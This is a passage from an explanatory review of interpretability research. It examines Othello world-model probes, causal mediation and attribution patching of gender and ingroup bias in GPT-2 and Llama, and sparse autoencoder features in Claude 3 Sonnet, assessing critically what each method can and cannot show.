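| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

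The two route models almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-route model's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's false map.

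The shortest-route model handled detours poorly. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the turn it produced with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. This fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 6% with a 10% chance. They also replaced 10% of each Othello model's moves with random legal ones. The synthetic version still completed 97% of games legally, but the championship version completed only 5%.

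The championship model's score of zero on the compression test probably overstates the problem. The test takes 30 sampled continuations, and a single disagreement is enough to fail a pair of openings. A model of human play may also have good reason to treat the same board differently after different openings, because the moves that led to it can reveal something about the players' style or strength. If a move's probability falls below 1% after one opening, the model may be treating it as unlikely rather than illegal. The detour failures are harder to excuse because the model then made illegal moves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, warn that good performance need not reflect the competence it suggests, and that some errors don't prove that the competence is missing. The championship model's best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, which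 suggests that the model may well have learned part of the game.

The architecture and the rules were the same, so the difference must come from the training games. But the synthetic collection was almost 180 times as large, and its random moves reached positions that experts avoid. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models learn more structure from random data than from real data. Their tests don't separate the effect of randomness from that of quantity, because their collection of random routes was also the largest.

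### What carries over to a new task

The synthetic model passed these tests, but models of this kind did less well in a second set of experiments. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model briefly on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to two that don't.

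On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84, even though the trained model's most probable next move was legal 99.9% of the time. The trained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it sometimes got squares wrong without changing which moves were legal. This suggests that the models keep enough of the board to find legal moves, but not necessarily all of it.

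Two points help reconcile this with Nanda's 99.6% probe accuracy. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time. A probe also measures whether the board can be read from the activations, while Vafa's test measures whether the model uses the board when it learns something new.

Random labels are a severe test, though. If a model encodes each square along its own direction, two boards that differ by one disc have very similar activations, so the model will tend to give them the same label. That is a sensible way to learn most facts about a board, but it lowers the score for telling boards apart. Othello training helped a good deal on more natural tasks in the same paper. A transformer with that training was 95.6% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one without it. The model evidently carries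 useful information about the board into new tasks, even if it doesn't treat each board as a unit.

Vafa and colleagues found a starker failure in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions of the next position were nearly perfect, and then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. When they ran a formula-fitting program on the force predictions, it found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems instead of Newton's law. The program did recover Newton's law from the predictions of a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

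Other researchers remain more confident about Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test without labelled examples, and consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies gave. The result strengthens the case that models encode the board, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to a detour or a new task.

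Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a model of the board. Vafa and colleagues cite other researchers who describe Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules for particular patterns. Narrow rules can still keep track of a board, and Li's and Nanda's edits show that the resulting representation guides the model's moves. Whether the rules together work in unfamiliar situations is a separate question.

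### The same picture from two networks

The championship and synthetic models behave differently when someone makes them continue from a move they didn't choose. Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of such networks. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all pixels draws one picture, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target. The other learned to reproduce the same picture by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that also trains language models.

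Because the inputs are points on a plane, researchers can also draw every neuron's response as a picture. In the evolved networks, these pictures tended to show meaningful parts and symmetries. In the networks trained by gradient descent, Kumar and colleagues saw what they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected pieces represent one concept, and entangled because things that ought to vary separately affect each other, so changing the hair colour in an image might also change the leaves in the background. When they varied individual weights, it was much more common in the evolved networks for one aspect of the picture to change while the rest stayed intact.

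No test of outputs can distinguish such a pair, because their outputs are identical. The differences appear only when somebody looks inside the networks, alters their weights or trains them further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly states that two representations can agree on everything observed and disagree after an intervention.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creative work and continued learning. They present this as a hypothesis and say that gradient descent need not always produce the flaw. The picture networks don't establish the hypothesis, because they are tiny, each draws a single image, and the two kinds differ in how they grew as well as in whether they had a target. The pairs do show that a network's output doesn't determine its internal organisation.

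### Why language is harder

Othello-GPT is one of the best-supported examples of an internal representation in a transformer. Researchers can read the board from its activations, and when they change the encoded board, the predicted moves change as the rules require. Both tests depend on being able to compute the correct board and legal moves. Researchers can't compute a correct answer for most of what people write about, since texts contradict each other and some are fiction. If a probe for "how feminine is this occupation" disagrees with a survey, the probe, the survey or the choice of concept could be at fault.

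Edits are harder to judge in language models for the same reason. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal after a researcher flips a disc in the model's encoded board. If a researcher changes the encoded gender of a nurse in a story, the pronoun should change, but it's unclear whether the rest of the story should.

The best Othello results also come from training on random games, an unusual kind of data that covers the possibilities far more evenly than people's writing does. Predicting legal moves requires knowledge of the board at nearly every step, whereas a language model can often predict the next word without knowing anyone's gender. Text is more like the championship games because people produced both for their own purposes, although language models train on vastly more data than those games provide.

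Vafa and colleagues (2024) tried their compression test on language models, using logic puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, so its compression score was 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are several generations old, and the scores are based on their written answers, which reveal little about their activations.

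Some questions about language have a correct answer that researchers can check, at least within a sentence. In "The nurse said that he was tired", "he" normally refers to the nurse. Researchers can test whether a model's activations reflect this and whether the model's next words depend on it.

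## Gendered pronouns and "us versus them" in GPT-2 and Llama

The sentence opening "The nurse said that" leaves the nurse's gender open, so a strong preference for "she" as the pronoun for the speaker is an association bias. After "The man said that", the pronoun should be "he". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this contrast to look for the parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that pass gender information from the occupation to the pronoun. Later studies applied faster methods to other biases and to Llama, a family of models from Meta.

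### Patching "man" into "nurse"

Causal mediation analysis comes from fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In Vig's experiments, changing "nurse" to "man" corresponds to taking the drug, and a component of GPT-2 corresponds to the aspirin.

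Vig and colleagues measured the outcome as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their example, GPT-2 gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 = 92.6$$

To find the indirect effect of one component, they left "nurse" in the prompt and patched in the value that the component has when the prompt contains "man". Suppose this raised "he" to 5.6% and lowered "she" to 20% (these two figures are made up). The ratio would be 0.28, and the indirect effect would be

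$$\frac{0.28}{0.14} - 1 = 1$$

so the component would account for a small part of the 92.6. The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, in which the prompt contains "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value. If the ratio were then 12.96, the direct effect would be 91.6, and the two effects would add up to the total. Nothing guarantees this in a transformer, but Vig and colleagues found that it nearly held for attention heads.

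They ran the test on 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations, using "woman" and the inverted ratio for stereotypically male occupations. The average total effect was 112.3 in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the sensitivity to gender comes from training.

The total effect measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 after "nurse", and if its ratio after "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Most of that effect would come from knowledge of English. In GPT-2, the logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each occupation is, which suggests that stereotypes account for some of the variation. But a component with a large indirect effect may simply carry the gender of "man".

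### How few parts carry the effect

Vig and colleagues called gender bias "sparse" because patching about 4% of neurons matched the effect of patching them all. They use "neurons" to mean the entries of the activation at the occupation word, in every layer including the embedding. The embedding and the first layer contained 57% of the neurons in that subset.

The 4% is less surprising than it sounds. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must produce the full effect. The embedding makes up 768 of the 9,984 entries (12 layers plus the embedding), or 7.7%. The experiment shows that about half as many entries are enough, which is interesting but isn't evidence of a small gender module deep inside the network.

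When Vig and colleagues patched the entries together, the effect was 112.3, but the effects of patching them one at a time summed to only 4.0. They took this as a sign that the entries amplify each other. Measuring effects as a ratio would produce some of this gap even without amplification. If 100 entries each multiply the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects are 0.05 each and sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131. Contributions that simply add in the logits would produce this pattern, because the softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings were consistent under other measures.

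To study attention heads, the researchers used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. If GPT-2 associates nurses with women, changing "she" to "he" should shift it from the first continuation to the second. The researchers then patched only the attention weights, which determine the words a head draws on. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended to the person whose job fit the gender stereotype for the pronoun, and one in layer 4 attended to the other person.

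The small number of heads may again understate how many matter, because many of the remaining heads reduced the effect. If five heads contributed 4, 3, 2, −2 and −3, the total would be 4, and the first head alone would match it even though all five matter. The effect was also modest. Changing the pronoun raised the ratio by about 12% on average across all prompts, and by 25% after the researchers dropped the prompts with negative or weak effects. The effect was larger in bigger models, reaching 105% in the largest GPT-2 on the selected prompts.

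### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Newer studies examine edges, which are connections between components. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can split a later component's input into one term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge, and a researcher can patch it without changing what the earlier component contributes to other components.

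GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by the usual count, so patching each one separately for 660 prompts would take over 21 million runs of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Afghan people are so", and record what every edge carries.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt of the same length, such as "Abc people are so", and record the same values.
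3. Choose a number *L* that summarises the output, such as the total probability of positive words, and compute its gradient for every edge in a single backward pass through the network. The gradient gives the rate at which *L* changes as each entry on the edge changes.
4. Estimate the effect of patching each edge as

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

Here *e* is the list of numbers on the edge. Suppose *e* is (1.0, 0.5) for the clean prompt and (0.4, 0.7) for the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The estimate is (−0.6)(0.3) + (0.2)(−0.1) = −0.20, so patching this edge should lower *L* by 0.20. Researchers rank the edges by the size of this number and call the top ones a circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when they ablate the other edges.

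The formula assumes that *L* changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. If the curve bends, the estimate is wrong. Suppose the patch moves an activation by 1, the slope at the start is 1, and the slope falls steadily to 0 by the end. The formula predicts a change of 1, but the real change is 0.5. The formula can also fail completely at the very bottom or top of a curve, where the gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

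Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The two agreed poorly (an *R*² of 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. On two of three tasks, however, the method was better than a slower automated one at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. This suggests that crude estimates can still rank many of the right edges near the top.

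Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the same shortcut on whole components and traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched component itself. For the five components that mattered most, the average error in GPT-2 was 18% of the range of true effects on a task about predicting names and 44% on a task about comparing numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 20% and 53%. One GPT-2 head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by the estimates, because they understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

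Their correction adds a term for the curvature:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where *δ* is the change in the activation, *g* is the gradient and *H* records how the gradient itself changes. In the example above, the curvature is −1, so the correction is −0.5 and the estimate becomes exactly right. Applied in five smaller steps, it cut the error on the GPT-2 name task to 3%, but on a factual task in Llama-3.1-8B the error only went from 53% to 49%. Other researchers have tried to improve the shortcut by averaging gradients along the path between the two prompts, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

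The studies of social bias below use the uncorrected estimate, so their lists of edges are a reasonable guide to where to look. Only real patching can show that those edges matter.

### Nationality and occupation

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They inserted 224 nationalities into the prompt "[nationality] people are so" and used a sentiment classifier to sort the ten most likely next words into positive and negative. For gender, they placed 320 occupations in sentences about someone who made a mistake or performed a miracle, and checked whether the next words were stereotypically male or female.

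They conclude that bias is concentrated in a few edges, but their bias measure fell by more than 90% only once they had ablated about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, or 60% in GPT-2 Large. Removing that many edges would also disrupt much of what a model does that is unrelated to bias.

The important edges also depended on the wording. Adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality sentence left little overlap between the old and new lists of top edges. The gender lists were more stable, and overlapped substantially between the mistake and miracle sentences. Nationality and gender shared few edges, so there was no sign of a general circuit for prejudice. However, the nationality prompts are completed with adjectives and the gender prompts with gendered words, so some of this separation may have little to do with bias.

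Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection of text, also changed which edges ranked highest. Chandna and colleagues found this both when they fine-tuned the models on positive statements about every nationality and when they separately fine-tuned them on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the test sentences. An engineer who fine-tunes a model would therefore have to compute its list of bias edges again.

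Patching the top edges with values from corrupted prompts usually reduced bias, but the damage to other abilities varied widely. In GPT-2 Small, patching 400 edges cut the nationality bias by 36%. It also lowered the model's scores by 23% on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and by 20% on a test of finding names in text. Patching the gender edges cut gender bias by 22% and lowered scores on the same tests by only 0.7% and 2.7%. In Llama-2, bias fell by 35% on one version of the nationality test, with almost no damage to other abilities. In GPT-2 Large, patching increased nationality bias by 9% for one wording and reduced it by 71% for the other.

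Chandna and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping general abilities. The uneven losses in those abilities suggest that the trade-off depends a lot on the bias, the model and the sentence. The researchers don't compare these results with the effect of patching random edges, which would show how much of the change comes from patching that many edges, whichever ones they are.

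### "We are so" and "they are so"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues made that comparison in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (October 2026), while studying a different bias. People often speak more warmly of their own group than of others, and earlier research found the same pattern in text that language models write. Prama and colleagues looked for the edges responsible in four models that are now old: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

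They wrote 660 prompts by combining 165 identities, from liberals and nurses to Yankees fans, with four templates. A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the matching outgroup prompt replaces "we" with "they". They measured sentiment with a list of 10,219 English words that people had rated for happiness from 1 to 9, counting words above 6 as positive and words below 4 as negative. A prompt's score is the total probability of positive words among the model's top predictions, minus that of negative words. If "proud", "lucky" and "poor" were the only rated words among the top predictions, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 8%, the score would be 0.22.

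To find the edges, the researchers corrupted the prompts in two ways. One replaced the identity with "abc", as in "Consider yourself abc. We are so". The other swapped "we" and "they". The researchers used the first method for most of the analysis because the resulting circuits came closer to the full model's score.

"We" appears in both the clean prompt and the "abc" prompt, so a difference between the two can only come from the identity. The high-ranking edges are those through which "liberals" or "nurses" changes how positive the next word is. They may include edges that distinguish "we" from "they", but the method doesn't single those out.

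The score itself raises a similar problem. A model that spoke equally warmly of both groups would score highly on "we" prompts and have no bias between the groups at all. The bias is the gap between the two scores, and for the next word that gap runs the wrong way. In all four models, the average score was higher for "they" than for "we":

| Model | "We" score | "They" score | "We" score kept by 30 edges | "They" score kept by 30 edges |
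|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.293 | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.289 | 14% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.246 | 19% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.267 | 36% | 29% |

The expected pattern does appear in longer text. Prama and colleagues generated 30-token continuations for 75 pairs of prompts per model, and the "we" versions were more positive in every model. The gap was largest in Llama-2 (0.228 for "we" and 0.119 for "they") and about 0.06 in the others. The models' longer continuations therefore seem to favour the ingroup, but the circuits were identified from predictions of a single next word, where the average scores don't show this pattern. The prompts may contribute to this, because "they" in "Consider yourself liberals. They are so" could refer to the liberals or to their opponents.

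### Do a few edges hold the bias?

Prama and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of edges accounts for most of the measured bias. They tested this first by keeping only the 30 top edges, ablating the rest and measuring how far the score moved from the full model's. For "we" prompts in GPT-2 Small it moved by 0.168 from a full score of 0.277. If the circuit scored below the full model, it kept

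$$1 - \frac{0.168}{0.277} = 0.39$$

or 39% of the score. The percentages in the table come from the same calculation, and they range from 14% to 39%. Prama and colleagues call this a substantial portion, but most of the score is missing in every case. They also rank the models by the raw difference, which makes Llama-2 look best on "we" prompts at 0.142. Its full score is so low that its 30 edges keep only 19% of it.

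Thirty edges are fewer than one in a thousand, so 39% could be impressive, depending on what the model would score with no edges kept or with 30 random ones. A model that has lost all information about the identity may still predict mildly positive words after "we are so".

The second test gives weaker support than it seems to, because it measured the attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much edges matter, rather than biased behaviour. The score fell by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 after Prama and colleagues removed the top-ranked 5% of edges. Suppose three of ten edges have estimated effects of 50, 30 and 10, and the other seven share the remaining 10. Removing those three lowers the total by 90%, even if the model's output barely changes. When Prama and colleagues patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small and measured the bias score again, it fell by only 5.66%.

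They repeated the patching in all four models and compared it with patching the same number of random edges. These are the results for 1% of the edges, with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, as one measure of damage:

| Model | Bias score, top edges | Bias score, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
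| GPT-2 Small | −3.24% | −1.62% | −7.00% | −5.45% |
| GPT-2 Large | −14.76% | −5.69% | −23.68% | −28.95% |
| Llama-2 7B | −26.41% | −6.27% | −64.23% | −65.57% |
| Llama-3 8B | −35.60% | −9.88% | −53.98% | −50.44% |

The top edges affected the score two to four times as much as the random ones, so the ranking does identify edges that matter more. The evidence that they hold most of the bias is weaker. Patching the top 1% of Llama-3's edges, about 5,400 connections, left nearly two-thirds of the score in place, and patching ten times as many made no further difference (a fall of 35.43%).

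This levelling off has a possible explanation that is more favourable to the claim. Patching every edge would turn the prompt into "Consider yourself abc. We are so", which probably still scores above zero. If that score were about 35% below the original, the top 1% of edges would carry nearly everything that the identity contributes in Llama-3. The average score on the "abc" prompts would show whether this is the case. The explanation doesn't work for GPT-2 Small, where the fall kept growing, from 3% to 6% to 15%, as Prama and colleagues patched 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges.

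### Damage to everything else

The same patches badly damaged the models' general abilities. Patching Llama-3's top 1% lowered its CoLA score by 21% and its HellaSwag score by 54%. The worst damage was to its prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text, which researchers measure by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A working model's perplexity on such text is usually in the single or double digits, but Llama-3's rose by about 101,000. Guessing at random among all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,256, so the patched model predicted this text little better than chance.

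A model in this state may produce less biased words simply because its predictions have become less coherent. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this and present the patching as a way to diagnose bias rather than remove it. They interpret the damage as evidence that the pathways for bias are entangled with those for language in general.

The results from patching random edges weaken that interpretation. Patching them reduced performance on HellaSwag and CoLA about as much as patching the bias edges did, and it raised Llama-3's perplexity by about 303,000, three times as much. Because patching almost any 5,400 active edges does such damage, the damage is little evidence about the bias edges in particular. The bias edges could still be entangled with other abilities, but to show this, researchers would need a smaller intervention that leaves the model working when applied to random edges.

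### Edges that move

Prama and colleagues also asked whether the same edges make models positive about "us" and negative about "them". They took the top 300 edges for each kind of prompt and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random lists would share less than 1%.

They suggest that the two circuits are more distinct in the larger models, though they warn against generalizing from four models that also differ in design and training data. An overlap above chance is also weak evidence that the circuits are related, since some edges, such as those into the final layers, probably matter for almost any prediction. Comparing the edge lists from two halves of the "we" prompts would help with both problems. If those lists shared only 40% of their edges in Llama-3, an overlap of 33% between "we" and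 "they" would hardly count as a difference.

Fine-tuning on Shakespeare changed the top edges here too, but by very different amounts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for "we" prompts and Llama-3 about half, while Llama-2 kept only 2%. Prama and colleagues then trained the models to reduce the bias, using examples and preferences between pairs of answers. Llama-3 kept none of its top "we" edges after this training, but GPT-2 Small kept 98%.

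The GPT-2 Small result is a problem for finding bias by inspecting edges. Prama and colleagues take it to mean that training can reduce biased behaviour while leaving the list of important edges almost the same. This can happen because the list records which edges matter for the score, and the same edges can carry a weaker or different signal. The list can also change almost completely after training on text unrelated to the groups in question.

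An edge is also a coarse unit. It carries the entire output of an attention head or a layer of neurons, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, that output mixes many features. Patching an edge replaces all of them at once, which may be one reason patching disrupts so much else. Researchers have since tried to reduce bias by ablating individual learned features instead, which requires separating the features first.

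## The learned features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers usually separate a language model's overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They do this after the language model's training is finished, without changing its weights.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showed in 2023 that this method worked on a tiny one-layer transformer. In May 2024 they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model then in public use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports features for landmarks, errors in code, gender bias and racist slurs.

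### Taking an activation apart

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For each learned feature *i*, the encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a list of weights, adds a constant, and turns a negative result into zero (the function ReLU):

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The result is the feature's strength. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d<sub>i</sub>* by this strength and adds everything up, together with a fixed list of numbers *b*, to reconstruct the activation:

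$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts *w*, *c*, *d* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *x* and those of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and pushes most of the strengths to zero. The factor ‖*d<sub>i</sub>*‖ is the length of the feature's direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Researchers choose the number of features and the constant *λ*, but not what the features stand for.

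Suppose a model's activation at "she" in "The nurse said she" is (2.1, 1.0, 0.1), and an autoencoder has the four features below. The labels and numbers are made up. Each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, *b* is zero and *λ* is 0.2.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder total | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0, 0) | 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Woman | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
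| Question | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.18 − 1.3 = −0.12 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (2.0, 0.9, 0). Each entry is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error is 0.03. The penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58, and the loss is 0.61. The first three features could reproduce the activation exactly, with strengths of 2.1, 1.0 and 0.1, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.64. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss by using only the "medicine" and "woman" features.

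The penalty also makes both strengths come out slightly too low. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their autoencoders. Many later designs, called TopK autoencoders, avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *K* largest strengths for each token.

In this example, the "chemistry" feature overlaps with the "medicine" feature, and only the constant of −1.3 keeps "chemistry" at zero. Real autoencoders have many more features than the activation has entries, so such overlaps are unavoidable.

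### From a numbered direction to a label

A trained autoencoder gives researchers a long list of numbered, unnamed directions, called features. To label a feature, they collect passages in which it is strong and passages in which it is weak or absent, then ask what the first group has in common. They usually ask a language model because nobody could read through millions of features.

Researchers then test the label on new passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. In simulation scoring, a language model uses only the label to predict how strong the feature will be on each token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real strengths. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that contain a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it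 judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The last two methods require less computation. Researchers often report their results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Templeton and colleagues used a related test for four features with simple labels. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each feature by how well the text matched the label. The text matched very well where a feature was strongly active, but often only loosely where it was weakly active. For example, a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

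This test measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to establish. A feature that responded to the bridge only in tourist guides would pass the test, even though it would miss mentions of the bridge in other texts. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge feature was on average the most active feature in each version.

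Automatic labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In the same study, the best single feature for telling whether a historical figure was male had a label about references to women. That label may be correct, since a feature for women can identify men by being inactive, but a feature's usefulness for a task doesn't establish what it represents.

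### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each autoencoder learned a set of directions, which researchers call a dictionary. Some features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining features (approximate) |
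|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three sparse autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. That is impressive for so few features, but it leaves up to 35% of the variation unexplained. A search for bias that uses only the features would miss anything in that remainder.

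The features did not simply duplicate the model's neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Random features also scored higher for interpretability than random neurons.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training text were less likely to have a feature of their own. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought they were probably missing features by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

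The size of the dictionary also affects how finely a concept is divided into features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. Whether researchers find a single "feature for nurses" in a model therefore depends partly on how many features they chose to have the dictionary learn.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

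Almost all of the bridge feature's strongest activations occurred on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

The researchers tested the effect of the Golden Gate Bridge feature by steering the model with it. At every token, they split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, fixed the feature at a chosen strength in the reconstruction, added the error back, and let the model continue. When they set the feature to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

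Steering of this kind is further evidence for the label, which the researchers had derived only from texts that activate the feature. But interesting effects usually appeared only when the researchers set a feature outside its normal range, so these effects are weak evidence of how much Claude normally uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues suspect they needed such high values because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features normally occur together.

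Ablation gives better evidence of how the model normally uses its features. The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

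The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt about the capital. Across this prompt and one other, a feature's activation had a correlation of just 0.12 with the effect of ablating it, compared with 0.81 for the gradient estimate from attribution patching. A feature that is strongly active during a biased answer may therefore have little effect on that answer. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant case somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps in this layer.

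### Features about bias

The largest dictionary had features for gender stereotypes, derogatory slurs, racist claims about crime, and texts that associate Muslims with terrorism. Templeton and colleagues examined one called "gender bias awareness" in more detail, which was active on text about gender imbalances in particular jobs, such as a comment that female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one. They then gave Claude the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and" and increased the feature's activation. Claude continued with female pronouns and discussed how women had historically dominated nursing.

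This feature may not be the one that normally leads Claude to write "she" after "nurse". It responds to people *discussing* the imbalance, so turning it up may only have made Claude write such a discussion. To connect the feature to an association bias, researchers would have to ablate it at its normal strength in ordinary sentences about nurses and see whether the preference for "she" shrank.

The researchers also raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. Claude then alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They say this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal operation, and that the experiment might have forced it to do something it had been trained to resist.

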